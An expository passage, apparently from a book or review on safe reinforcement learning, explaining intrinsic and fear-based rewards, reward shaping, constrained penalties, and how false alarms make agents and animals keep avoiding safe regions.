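The number of agents in their simulations also stayed at 60, however badly a generation did. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) point out that research combining evolution and learning often leaves out the possibility of extinction. If a population can't die out, there is always another generation to benefit from the deaths in the previous one.

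### The best reward for a limited learner

If evolution shapes a reward, we might expect the best one to be fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is often wrong. They define the optimal reward function for a particular learning agent as:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's lifetime history as it learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history, such as the amount of food eaten. E averages over the environments the agent might be born into and the chance events of its life. The agent tries to maximise r, but the search scores r only by the resulting fitness.

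The search includes the reward that copies fitness, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that copy. The optimal reward does better when the agent can't make full use of the copy, because its life is too short, its senses are too limited or its model of the world is wrong.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a three-by-three grid. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same cell. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

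The bird learns a model of its world and always takes the action that looks best according to the model. The model assumes that the bird's current observation contains everything it needs to know, so it can't keep track of which corridors the bird has already checked. The researchers searched over rewards of this form:

r = β_F × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for an action the bird has just taken there, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, so it rewards the bird for taking actions it hasn't taken there recently.

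| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than random movement. It usually found one worm and then got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had eaten before, and the next worm never appears there. With the best reward, the bird had the same faulty model, but the reward's second term kept driving it to check the other corridors.

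The argument also applies to harm, although nothing in this experiment can hurt the bird. An agent with one life can't learn from a fatal fall, however much the fall reduces its fitness. It would do better with a reward that penalised approaching the edge, even though approaching the edge does not itself reduce fitness.

The optimal reward also has a lasting influence on the agent. Singh and colleagues contrast it with shaping rewards, which are added to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A shaping reward's influence fades as the agent learns, so it can't make up for a permanent limitation such as the bird's faulty model.

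### When the environments change

Singh and colleagues expect the reward to capture what all the environments have in common and the agent to learn the rest. In another experiment, agents always had to open boxes to get food, but the positions of the boxes changed from one life to the next. The best reward function gave agents reward for opening boxes, and each agent learned where its own boxes were.

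Relying on a regularity that holds in most environments can be fatal in the rest. Suppose walkers with one life each start in the middle of a corridor with a pit at one end and the goal at the other. The pit is on the left in 90% of corridors and on the right in the other 10%. Rewarding every step to the right and equally penalizing every step to the left brings 90% of walkers to the goal, compared with 50% of those that move at random. If the search can choose only among rewards for direction, it will pick this one, which sends every walker in the other 10% of corridors into the pit.

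A penalty for stepping towards a visible drop would protect the walkers in both kinds of corridor, but the search can find it only if the designer includes "visible drop" among the features a reward can use. Because the search maximises average fitness, it may also select a reward that allows a rare disaster but brings a small gain everywhere else.

The search also requires many agent lifetimes. For the box experiment, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions. At 200 lives each, the number behind their reported averages, the search would take 10.8 million lives, which no designer could run with real robots.

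### Learning the reward by gradient

A gradient method is cheaper because it adjusts the reward while a single agent is learning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) describe one in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. The policy has parameters θ, and the intrinsic reward comes from a neural network with parameters η. Each round has two updates:

θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the external plus intrinsic return)

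η′ = η + β × (effect of θ′ on the external return) × (effect of η on θ′)

The agent first improves its policy using both the intrinsic and external rewards. The program then works out which small changes to the intrinsic reward would have led to a policy that earned more external reward, and keeps those changes. On Atari games and simulated robots, the method improved on standard algorithms in most cases.

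This method stalls in the corridor with a silent pit. The program has to estimate the effect of θ′ on the external return from the agent's own experience. Every return is 0 until the walker first reaches the goal, so the estimate and the second product are also 0, and the intrinsic reward keeps its arbitrary starting values. If these values leave the walker moving at random, it falls an average of 49 times before it reaches the goal. They could also push it towards the pit, and nothing would correct them. The method can turn occasional external rewards into more frequent guidance, but the agent has to receive a nonzero external reward first.

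External reward collected over many lifetimes can be used to train an intrinsic reward for new agents. Zheng, Oh and colleagues did this in small grid worlds in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). In one of these worlds, object A was worth between −1 and 1 in each life, object B between −0.5 and 0, and object C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C and to avoid B, which was never worth collecting.

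The reward also remained useful when the researchers changed which action had which effect, because it specified only what to seek, and the agent learned how to get it. If B became valuable, the reward would mislead the agent, which would have little reason to discover the change.

### Borrowing a driver's pulse

People already have a sense of danger, and some of it shows in their bodies. When a person becomes alarmed, the blood vessels in the fingers narrow and the pulse there weakens. McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Visceral Machines*, recorded this response in people driving a simulated car, then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse from the view in front of the car.

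The network gives an agent an intrinsic reward at every step, with no person present. A view that would make a human driver tense, such as a wall coming up fast, lowers the reward before any collision. In simulated driving, agents trained on both this signal and the task reward learned faster and collided less during training than agents trained on the task reward alone.

The drivers could provide this information without crashing, because people react as danger approaches. But pulse measures arousal, which also rises with excitement or effort, and the pulse changes slightly after the event that causes the reaction. People also react weakly to hazards they can't see, such as black ice.

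The network has learned which images coincided with a weak pulse in drivers using one simulator. It will still output a number on a real road or in fog, but that number isn't based on any driver's response to such scenes. The original drivers would probably have noticed the difference and become more alert.

### Asking people about imagined accidents

A person can also label dangerous behaviour directly, but the agent ordinarily has to behave dangerously first. ReQueST, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed with DeepMind, avoids this by asking the person about behaviour that never took place (*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, 2019).

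The program first uses existing recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It uses this model to generate imagined sequences of behaviour, and a person labels the states in them, for example as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks then learns to predict the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training, choosing actions that the networks rate highly.

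The choice of what to imagine matters, because random behaviour would rarely show anything informative. ReQueST searches for four kinds of sequence:

- ones with a high predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the networks wrongly approve of
- ones with a low predicted reward, which produce examples of danger
- ones on which the networks disagree
- ones unlike anything the person has already labelled

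In a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, the resulting reward models worked better than those from earlier methods when the agent started from different places than in training. These tests used programs that knew the correct labels instead of people, so the labels had no errors from fatigue or misjudgment.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used human contractors to help train an agent to collect objects in a first-person task. The contractors supplied safe recordings of the task, then labelled imagined videos. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

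ReQueST works in a new environment only if the human labels and the model that predicts what will happen both still apply there. If a person has labeled driving off the track as unsafe, that label may still be right on a wet track. But a model trained on dry tracks will predict that the car can brake in time, so the agent will approach bends too fast even though it has correctly learned that leaving the track is bad. A model trained only on recordings of safe behavior may also predict accidents poorly, and a person can't label a hazard that never appears in the video the model generates.

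### Danger signals from pretrained models

Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of pictures with captions, can supply a rough idea of danger without new labels. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) use one in *VLM-RL*, a method for training simulated self-driving cars. The designer writes one sentence describing a desirable scene, such as a clear road, and another describing a collision. The pretrained model CLIP measures how well the current picture matches each sentence:

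reward = a × (match with the safe sentence) − b × (match with the collision sentence)

The weights a and b set how much each match counts. The signal is available from the first step of training, before the car has hit anything. Huang and colleagues report a 10.5% lower collision rate and a 104.6% higher route completion rate than the best earlier methods. They also report that the car drove well in scenarios it had not trained on. Their full reward also uses information such as the car's speed, so these figures don't show how much CLIP contributed.

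CLIP was trained on far more kinds of scene than four or five drivers could encounter in a simulator, which should help when the surroundings change. However, it learned from captions, and people seldom caption the moment before an accident. A reward based on single images can also fail to capture the car's speed, much as the single-image fear model in Sidewalk failed to capture the agent's walking direction.

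## Combining the internal signal with the task reward

VLM-RL requires choosing how much weight to give each part of its reward. The choice matters even when the internal signal is accurate, because the agent maximises the combined total, possibly in a way nobody intended. A designer can subtract the signal from the task reward, add it in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, use it to enforce a limit, or let it influence the agent's actions separately.

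### Subtracting a fixed penalty

Suppose an internal signal rates every moment as slightly dangerous and subtracts c from the corridor walker's reward at each step. This has the same effect as a penalty meant to make the agent hurry. From cell 2, the pit, which carries no penalty of its own, becomes a better choice than the goal once c exceeds 1/96. From cell k the threshold is 1/(100 − 2k), which is 0.02 at cell 25 and 0.05 at cell 40. From cell 50 onwards, no per-step penalty can make the pit the better choice. Adding a penalty of 1 for the fall would only double the threshold at cell 2, to 1/48.

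Even a penalty well below these thresholds can teach the agent to enter the pit and die. The thresholds come from comparing the best possible routes, but an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet received the reward there. It has received only penalties, and the shortest route leads into the pit. In Sidewalk, an almost constant fear penalty shortened the agent's life in much the same way.

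A penalty that applies only near real danger is less risky, but it can count the same risk several times. Suppose an agent must cross a ten-step bridge to reach a goal worth 1, with a 4% chance of falling off at each step. Its chance of falling on the way is 34%. A perfect fear model that estimates the chance of a fall within five steps gives a score of 0.18 on the first half of the bridge and less after that. These scores add up to an average of 1.1 per attempt, so with a penalty weight of 1, the agent would lose more than the goal is worth, and it stays where it is. A designer who considered a fall as bad as reaching the goal is good would want it to cross, since it would succeed about two times out of three. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the reward lost to intrinsic fear is little help here, because the whole route lies in the danger zone.

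In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) tried several fixed penalty weights in the strategy game *StarCraft*, where a team of agents controlled eight soldiers against eight enemy soldiers. The penalty is based on the number of soldiers the team loses, and if any enemies are left at the end, the team's survivors generally count as lost too. A weight of 1 gives typical differences in this number as much influence as typical differences in task reward.

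| Penalty weight | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0% |

With a penalty weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat and incurred the maximum cost. Fighting well would have incurred a lower cost, so avoiding combat wasn't the best policy even with the heavy penalty. The penalty seems to have kept the agents from learning to fight because it took effect before they had learned the task.

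### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, gaining more reward with every lap.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to guide an agent without this problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds an extra reward at every step:

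F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Without discounting, F is the change in potential. If a step towards the goal adds 3 to the reward, the step back subtracts 3, so a loop back to the starting state adds nothing overall.

The proof for whole episodes adds up the extra rewards. Over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

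The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The same happens over any number of steps N, which leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

The potential has to be 0 wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. Otherwise, shaping can make the agent prefer a worse ending. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the endings are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent picks the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

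*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the other conditions. In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded, so that the final term shrinks to zero. The potential may change during training, as a fear model's scores do, as long as each step uses the current version for the old state and the next version for the new state.

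Shaping can speed up learning a great deal. If the potential of cell k in the corridor is k/100 and there is no discounting, every step to the right adds 0.01 to the reward and every step to the left subtracts 0.01, long before the walker has found the goal. This also prevents many falls, because the walker soon learns to head away from the pit. But the designer has to know which direction the goal is in to choose such a potential.

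A potential based on danger alone gives weaker protection. Suppose each cell's potential is minus its fear score from the earlier corridor example, which makes it −0.625 in cell 1, −0.25 in cell 2, −0.125 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. A step from cell 2 to cell 1 then has a shaping reward of −0.375. The next step, into the pit, has a shaping reward of 0.625, because the pit ends the episode and must have a potential of 0. The two rewards add up to 0.25, the same total as for walking from cell 2 to the goal.

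The early penalty can still make the walker turn back at first, but the effect doesn't last. Bahrpeyma explains that a tabular Q-learner with shaping makes the same greedy or ε-greedy choices as one without shaping whose initial values equal the potentials. The danger potential therefore has the same effect as starting cell 1 at a value of −0.625. Each fall with a reward of 0 weakens this warning. On the first fall, the error is +0.625, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of cell 1 rises to about −0.31.

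Potential-based shaping therefore can't make an agent avoid harm that the external reward ignores. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a box and can reach its destination in 10 steps by knocking over a vase or in 14 by going round it. With γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth 0.914 and 0.878. Any potential function shifts both values by the same amount, so breaking the vase is still the robot's best option.

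A designer could deliberately break the rule about final states and leave the pit with a potential of −1. Falling would then lower the walker's return by 1, which is useful but amounts to a fixed penalty. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other extra reward for individual steps preserves the best policies in every environment.

### A limit with an adjustable penalty

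A designer who doesn't know the right penalty weight can choose how much harm to accept and let the program find the weight. The agent then maximises its expected task return J while keeping its expected cost per episode, J_C, within a limit d:

maximise J subject to J_C ≤ d

A common method trains the policy to maximise J − λJ_C. After each batch of episodes, it adjusts λ, which researchers call the multiplier:

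λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost in the batch and η is the step size. The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why this method tends to oscillate. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit, and by then it is too high. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the limit is 10, η is 0.1, and training changes the cost by 5(1 − λ) per round, so that λ = 1 would hold it steady. The cost starts at 10 and λ at 0. In each round, the program first updates λ from the previous cost and then trains the policy.

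| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 2.06 | 1.72 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cost | 15.0 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Cost with faster response | 15.0 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.3 |

The cost peaks in round 2, but the multiplier doesn't peak until round 5, when it is twice as high as it needs to be. The agent becomes far too cautious, the multiplier drops to zero, and the cost rises above the limit again.

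The last row shows a remedy from Stooke and colleagues, which adds to the penalty weight a term proportional to the current violation, here 0.1(C − d). This term falls to zero as soon as the cost returns to the limit, so the swings are smaller and die away. Their full method, PID control, also responds to how fast the cost is changing. It reduced the oscillations and the violations in simulated robot tasks.

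Damping cannot remove the delay caused by rare costs. Suppose the designer allows one fall per hundred episodes, but the walker falls once in fifty. With η = 0.1 and an update after every episode, a fall raises λ by 0.099 and each safe episode lowers it by 0.001. The multiplier gains about 0.05 every fifty episodes, so it takes about 1,000 episodes and 20 falls to reach 1. A larger η would speed this up but make the penalty jump after every fall. With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never decrease, because no episode has a negative cost.

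Shmueli and Shperberg saw both problems in their *StarCraft* battles. With a limit of zero casualties, the multiplier reached only 0.54 after 100,000 steps, and the average cost was 2.05, slightly worse than with a fixed weight. With PID control, using settings chosen for a different task, the penalty weight passed 8 within 600 steps. The agents then avoided combat and won no battles, just as they had with a fixed weight of 5.

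In a second task, a simulated two-legged robot had to run without spending too long above a speed limit. When the time allowed above that speed was short, the multiplier let the robot exceed it by a factor of 3.6, while a fixed weight of 1 kept the robot within it and earned about the same task reward. When more time was allowed, the multiplier did better, because the fixed weight made the robot more cautious than necessary and reduced its reward by 10% to 25%. So an adjustable penalty is most useful when the designer can't find a good weight by trial and error, but that is also when mistakes in adjusting it are least acceptable.

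*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that can apply the penalty before the average cost passes the limit. The method adds the average cost of recent episodes to a second average cost that gives more weight to episodes with high reward, and the penalty starts when the sum exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit is 10, the ordinary average is 6 and the weighted average is 8, the sum is 14 and the agent receives a penalty. The extra weight makes sense because the agent is likely to repeat its most rewarding episodes, so their cost hints at future costs. But if no episode has had any cost, both averages are 0 and there is no penalty.

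A dense internal signal can replace the rare cost. SAGE, the driving system with a fear score, adjusts its penalty weight based on average fear, so even drives without a collision help set the weight. The limit then applies to fear, and it constrains accidents only as far as the fear score predicts them.

### Fear as a separate system

All these methods give each action a single score, so a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Animals may keep fear partly separate from reward. Psychologists distinguish instrumental learning, in which an animal learns what its actions lead to, from Pavlovian learning, in which a cue for pain triggers an automatic response such as pulling back.

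Mahajan and colleagues, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, a study in the journal *eLife*, modelled an agent with both systems. The instrumental system learns from rewards and punishments together. The fear system learns only how much pain to expect in each state, and it favours actions that withdraw from danger:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω) × advantage + ω × expected pain

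score of any other action = (1 − ω) × advantage

The advantage is the instrumental system's estimate of how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and ω is the weight of fear. The agent chooses actions with higher scores more often. Suppose going forward has an advantage of 0, withdrawing has an advantage of −0.2, and the expected pain is 0.3. With ω = 0.1, withdrawing scores −0.15 and the agent usually goes forward. With ω = 0.5, withdrawing scores 0.05 and becomes the more likely choice.

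A constant ω would leave the agent just as fearful after it had learned its way around. Mahajan and colleagues therefore tie ω to uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its temporal-difference errors, ignoring their sign, and computes:

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The constant κ sets the scale. Fear has more influence when the agent's predictions are often wrong, and control shifts to the instrumental system as they improve.

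They tested this in a small grid where the goal gave a reward of 1 and each painful cell a reward of −0.1. One move in ten randomly went off course. Over 1,000 episodes, agents with a fixed ω of 0.5 suffered less pain than agents with an ω of 0.1 but took more steps. Agents with an ω of 0.9 did badly on both measures, because they avoided pain so strongly that they took very long to find the goal, and each episode continued until they found it. Agents with a flexible ω suffered almost as little pain as those at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Their ω settled at 0.42 instead of zero because the random slips kept causing errors.

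In another maze, a larger reward lay behind a painful patch and a smaller one on a safe path. The larger reward was only marginally better after discounting, and an agent without fear chose each about equally often. Fixed fear shifted the choice towards the smaller, safer reward. In a third maze with three routes, raising ω to about 0.7 reduced pain, but raising it further could make the agent suffer more pain and take longer.

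These results show that a suitable setting exists, but Mahajan and colleagues had to search for it separately in each maze. They also trained the withdrawal responses beforehand in the same maze, with punishments only. They regard this as a stand-in for evolution, but an artificial agent would have to receive those punishments itself or get the responses from somewhere else.

One of the study's peer reviewers objected that an ordinary learner with larger punishments might do just as well. Mahajan and colleagues accepted that this was possible. They argued that a separate fear system has an advantage, because later rewards can't erase its memory of punishment, but not that it is necessary. The reviewer also pointed out that a fixed weighting isn't strictly safe, because a large enough reward still leads the agent to its death. In the example with ω = 0.5, if withdrawing had an advantage of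 −2, it would score −0.85 and the agent would go forward despite the same expected pain. Fear fully overrides the task only at ω = 1, when the agent ignores the task altogether. The reviewer suggested cutting off dangerous options at a fixed threshold, which is close to how a safety critic filters actions.

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers saw a series of coloured jellyfish and had to touch each one or pull their hand back. The wrong choice led to an electric shock 80% of the time and the right choice 20% of the time. For two of the four colours, the shocks came at random regardless of what the person did during the first half of the 240 trials, then became avoidable in the second half.

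The volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected from guessing and about 66 from always choosing correctly. Direct tests found no statistically significant withdrawal bias in choices or reaction times. However, a learning model with flexible fear explained both choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear. Adding a general tendency to approach or withdraw regardless of the colour improved the model most, followed by making fear flexible.

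This evidence is suggestive at best. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a fear response that faded with practice would probably fit much the same pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain over time. The experiment also offered no reward apart from avoiding shocks, so it didn't test whether flexible fear helps people balance safety against a separate goal.

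### What the designer has to know in advance

To set a fixed penalty, the designer has to know how much task reward a given amount of danger is worth. This depends on the size of the task reward, the length of an episode and how much danger a good route involves. The last two are often unknown until an agent has solved the task. In the corridor, the safe range for c depends on the distances to the goal and the pit.

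Potential-based shaping requires the least knowledge about the signal, because even a badly wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged, although it can slow learning. However, the designer has to be sure that the external reward already penalizes every harm that matters.

With a constraint, the designer decides how much danger is acceptable instead of how to weigh danger against reward. Engineers can often take this limit from a safety standard or a repair budget. But the program still needs to measure the danger, and the designer needs a step size that suits how often danger arises.

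To add a separate fear system, the designer has to know which actions count as withdrawal in each state and how large the prediction errors will be, because κ converts those errors into the weight ω. In the original corridor, every reward and prediction is 0 until the first success, so the errors are 0, ω stays at 0, and fear has no influence. For fear to have an influence before then, the designer would have to supply both the expected pain and a source of uncertainty.

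## False alarms: when safe regions are avoided

An internal signal's mistakes carry over into the agent's behaviour, however a designer combines the signal with the task reward. One such mistake is the false alarm, in which the signal marks a safe region as harmful. Avoiding a safe region does no damage, but a false alarm is harder to correct than a missed harm. An agent that stays away from a region collects no evidence there and never learns that it is safe, whereas an agent that enters a harmful region at least gets evidence of the mistake when it is hurt. The empowerment-driven agent that never left its starting position was stuck in this way.

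### A good shortcut and a bad first trip

Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.5 per trip on a familiar road. It finds a shortcut where it earns 1 on 70% of trips and 0 on the rest, when it slips and drops its parcel. The shortcut is the better route, averaging 0.7 per trip, but the robot doesn't know this. It keeps using the shortcut as long as its average earnings there are at least 0.5, and otherwise goes back to the road for good.

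The robot gives up as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. Call the chance that this ever happens x. Either the first trip fails, or it succeeds and the robot later has to lose its lead and then fall one behind:

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The applicable solution is x = 3/7, so about 43% of robots permanently abandon the better route, 70% of them after a single trip.

The opposite mistake, trusting a bad shortcut, corrects itself. If the shortcut succeeds on only 30% of trips, a robot may get lucky at first, but its failures will eventually outnumber its successes and it will give up. This takes 2.5 trips on average.

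A learner that avoids an option it has misjudged never gets the information that would correct its belief, as Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They explore how ordinary learning from experience could make people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture.

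Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the result to learners that take fewer samples of whatever looks worse, without giving up on it completely. Suppose every robot tries the good shortcut once, then makes three more trips if the first succeeded and only one more if it failed. On average, the robots whose first trip succeeded end with an estimate of 0.775, and those whose first trip failed end with 0.35. The average across all the robots is 0.65, below the true 0.7, because a good first result is averaged with three more trips and a bad one with only one.

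### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Psychologists found the same problem in animals. In a typical experiment, a light or buzzer warns of an electric shock, which the animal can prevent by jumping over a barrier. In the 1940s Orval Mowrer explained this behavior with two-factor theory. The animal first learns to fear the warning because a shock follows it. It then learns to jump because getting away from the warning reduces its fear, which acts as a reward.

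*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews an early experiment in which Richard Solomon and his colleagues trained dogs to jump at the sound of a buzzer to avoid a shock. They then played the buzzer repeatedly without a shock, which normally removes fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the shock device had been turned off for good. The theory implies that the jumping should have faded, because without shocks the buzzer should stop frightening the dogs, and without fear there is no relief to reward the jump.

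Animals can learn to avoid a danger that has already gone. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes rodents that first received shocks about ten seconds after a light came on and could not prevent them. The experimenters then gave the rodents a way to jump to safety and switched the shocks off at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents jumped sooner and sooner. They kept avoiding the shock that no longer came, and stayed past the time when it used to arrive only after about 270 trials.

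Well-trained animals also don't look afraid. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* cites Solomon's observation that they "learn to relax" when the warning comes on. The review also describes a later test in which the warning sounded while rats were working for food. It interrupted them less if they had been through 27 avoidance trials. Two-factor theory says that fear motivates avoidance, but here fear declines while avoidance stays strong.

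### Maia's explanation

In 2010 the psychologist Tiago Maia showed that the actor and critic of the pole-balancing system can explain this pattern. The critic's negative values correspond to fear, and the actor's weights correspond to the habit of jumping.

Suppose staying put after the light brings a shock worth −1, and jumping leads to a safe side worth 0. The critic's learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. After each trial, the actor adds the critic's prediction error to the animal's tendency to repeat the action it just took. The experimenter turns the shocks off after trial 10, and on trial 11 the animal stays put by mistake.

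| Trial | Action | Error | Value of the light afterwards | Tendency to stay | Tendency to jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay, shock | −1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Stay, shock | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | Jump | +0.75 | −0.38 | −1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Jump | +0.38 | −0.19 | −1.50 | 1.13 |
| 10 | Jump | +0.006 | −0.003 | −1.50 | 1.49 |
| 11 | Stay, no shock | +0.003 | −0.001 | −1.50 | 1.49 |

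On the first two trials, the critic learns a negative value for the light. The first jump then takes the animal from a state with value −0.75 to one with value 0, producing a positive error that is the counterpart of Mowrer's relief. But the critic also learns from each jump that safety follows the light, so the light's value rises back towards 0. By trial 10, both the fear and the error have almost gone.

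At this point the two theories make different predictions. In two-factor theory, a jump that relieves no fear isn't rewarded, so the animal should gradually stop jumping. In the actor-critic model, an outcome that matches the prediction produces an error of zero, so the actor's weights don't change. The tendency to jump stops growing but doesn't shrink. Even the mistake on trial 11 changes almost nothing, because an animal that no longer expects a shock learns little from not getting one.

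The model therefore explains why the dogs kept jumping after the buzzer no longer frightened them, and why the rats avoided the shock without seeming afraid. It also explains how avoidance can begin without external reward. For artificial agents, it implies that a designer could inspect the critic and find no sign of alarm even though the agent never enters the region.

The example so far predicts that avoidance lasts forever, but the rodents eventually stopped. Adding a small penalty for jumping fixes this. If the penalty is 0.05 per jump, the light's value settles at −0.05, and staying by mistake produces a prediction error of +0.05. Each time the animal stays, it becomes slightly more likely to stay again, but a well-trained animal rarely stays. If the odds of jumping rather than staying are e raised to the tendency to jump minus the tendency to stay, the animal needs roughly 240 trials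 to become as likely to stay as to jump.

Moutoussis and colleagues add a second reason for the delay. Their model divides the time between the light and the shock into several states. An animal that jumps in the first state rarely experiences the later ones, so those states keep their negative values, just as the robot's estimate of the shortcut stays low. Occasionally the animal jumps a little late, finds the next state harmless, and becomes more willing to stay there.

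*Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence that draws on Maia's account, points out that actor-critic models have largely ignored innate defences such as freezing, which can help or hinder the response an experimenter wants. The models also don't fully include controllability. Dogs that have received inescapable shocks are later slow to escape when they can, even though the relief from escaping should teach an actor-critic agent the new escape route.

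### A light that marks safety

*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* (2015) further tested an actor-critic model by simulating an experiment with rats. When a tone began, the rats had one minute to press a lever to prevent a series of shocks. A safe interval followed, and for half of the rats a flashing light marked it. After 240 trials, the experimenters stopped both the shocks and the light. Female rats trained with the light stopped pressing sooner than females trained without it, but the light made no difference among males.

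The simulated females received a stronger shock (−8 instead of −4) and had a critic that learned a fifth as fast. The researchers based these choices on evidence about rats' sensitivity to shock and their dopamine receptors. The model reproduced the difference between the sexes with both changes, but not when only the shock was changed.

In the simulations, the critic assigned the light a positive value, although nothing in the task was pleasant. The cage had a negative value because shocks happened there, and the light marked the minutes without shocks. Pressing the lever therefore led to something with a positive value, and when the light disappeared, pressing lost part of its reward.

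The light sped up learning in the model's simulated males but had no significant effect on learning in real rats of either sex. The researchers chose the model's settings with the sex difference in mind, so its match with the real rats is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Others could test the model's prediction that a light first shown after the shocks stop should not have the same effect.

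The result suggests caution about giving artificial agents a bonus for reaching a refuge, because the bonus would keep rewarding retreat after the danger had gone.

### How artificial agents get false alarms

Fear can keep an agent from learning the full value of a reward it is able to reach. One maze in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* had a larger reward behind a painful patch. With stronger fixed fear, the agent learned values that were too low for the cells leading to that reward, even though its ordinary value function had no fear built into it.

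Fear also spreads to things that resemble a danger. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups. After the experimenters paired one symbol with a shock, people also avoided other symbols from its group, although these had never been paired with a shock and had nothing else in common with it. A neural network also generalises by similarity, and the similarities it relies on may be no better a guide to danger. The Sidewalk fear model that evaluated single images penalised almost every view of a road.

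*Modeling Trait Anxiety* suggests two ways anxiety could make people avoid too much. More things may come to trigger fear, or avoiding may take priority over exploring. Each would reinforce the other. In an artificial agent, the first corresponds to a fear model that gives high scores to too many states, and the second to a penalty weight that is too high.

Labels can cause false alarms even when the fear model learns them perfectly. Intrinsic fear labels the last k states before a catastrophe as dangerous. A robot might cross a lobby shortly before it reaches a staircase, and fall on the stairs in one trip out of a hundred. The 2016 algorithm adds nothing to its lists of safe and dangerous states after a safe trip, so the lobby ends up only on the danger list. The fear model's score for the lobby then approaches 1, even though the robot has never had an accident there and 99% of its crossings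 don't lead to one.

Some designers overestimate risk on purpose. A conservative safety critic raises its risk estimate for any action that the policy proposes more often than the agent has tried it. If the filter then blocks the action while the policy keeps proposing it, the gap between proposals and attempts widens, and the estimate can keep rising.

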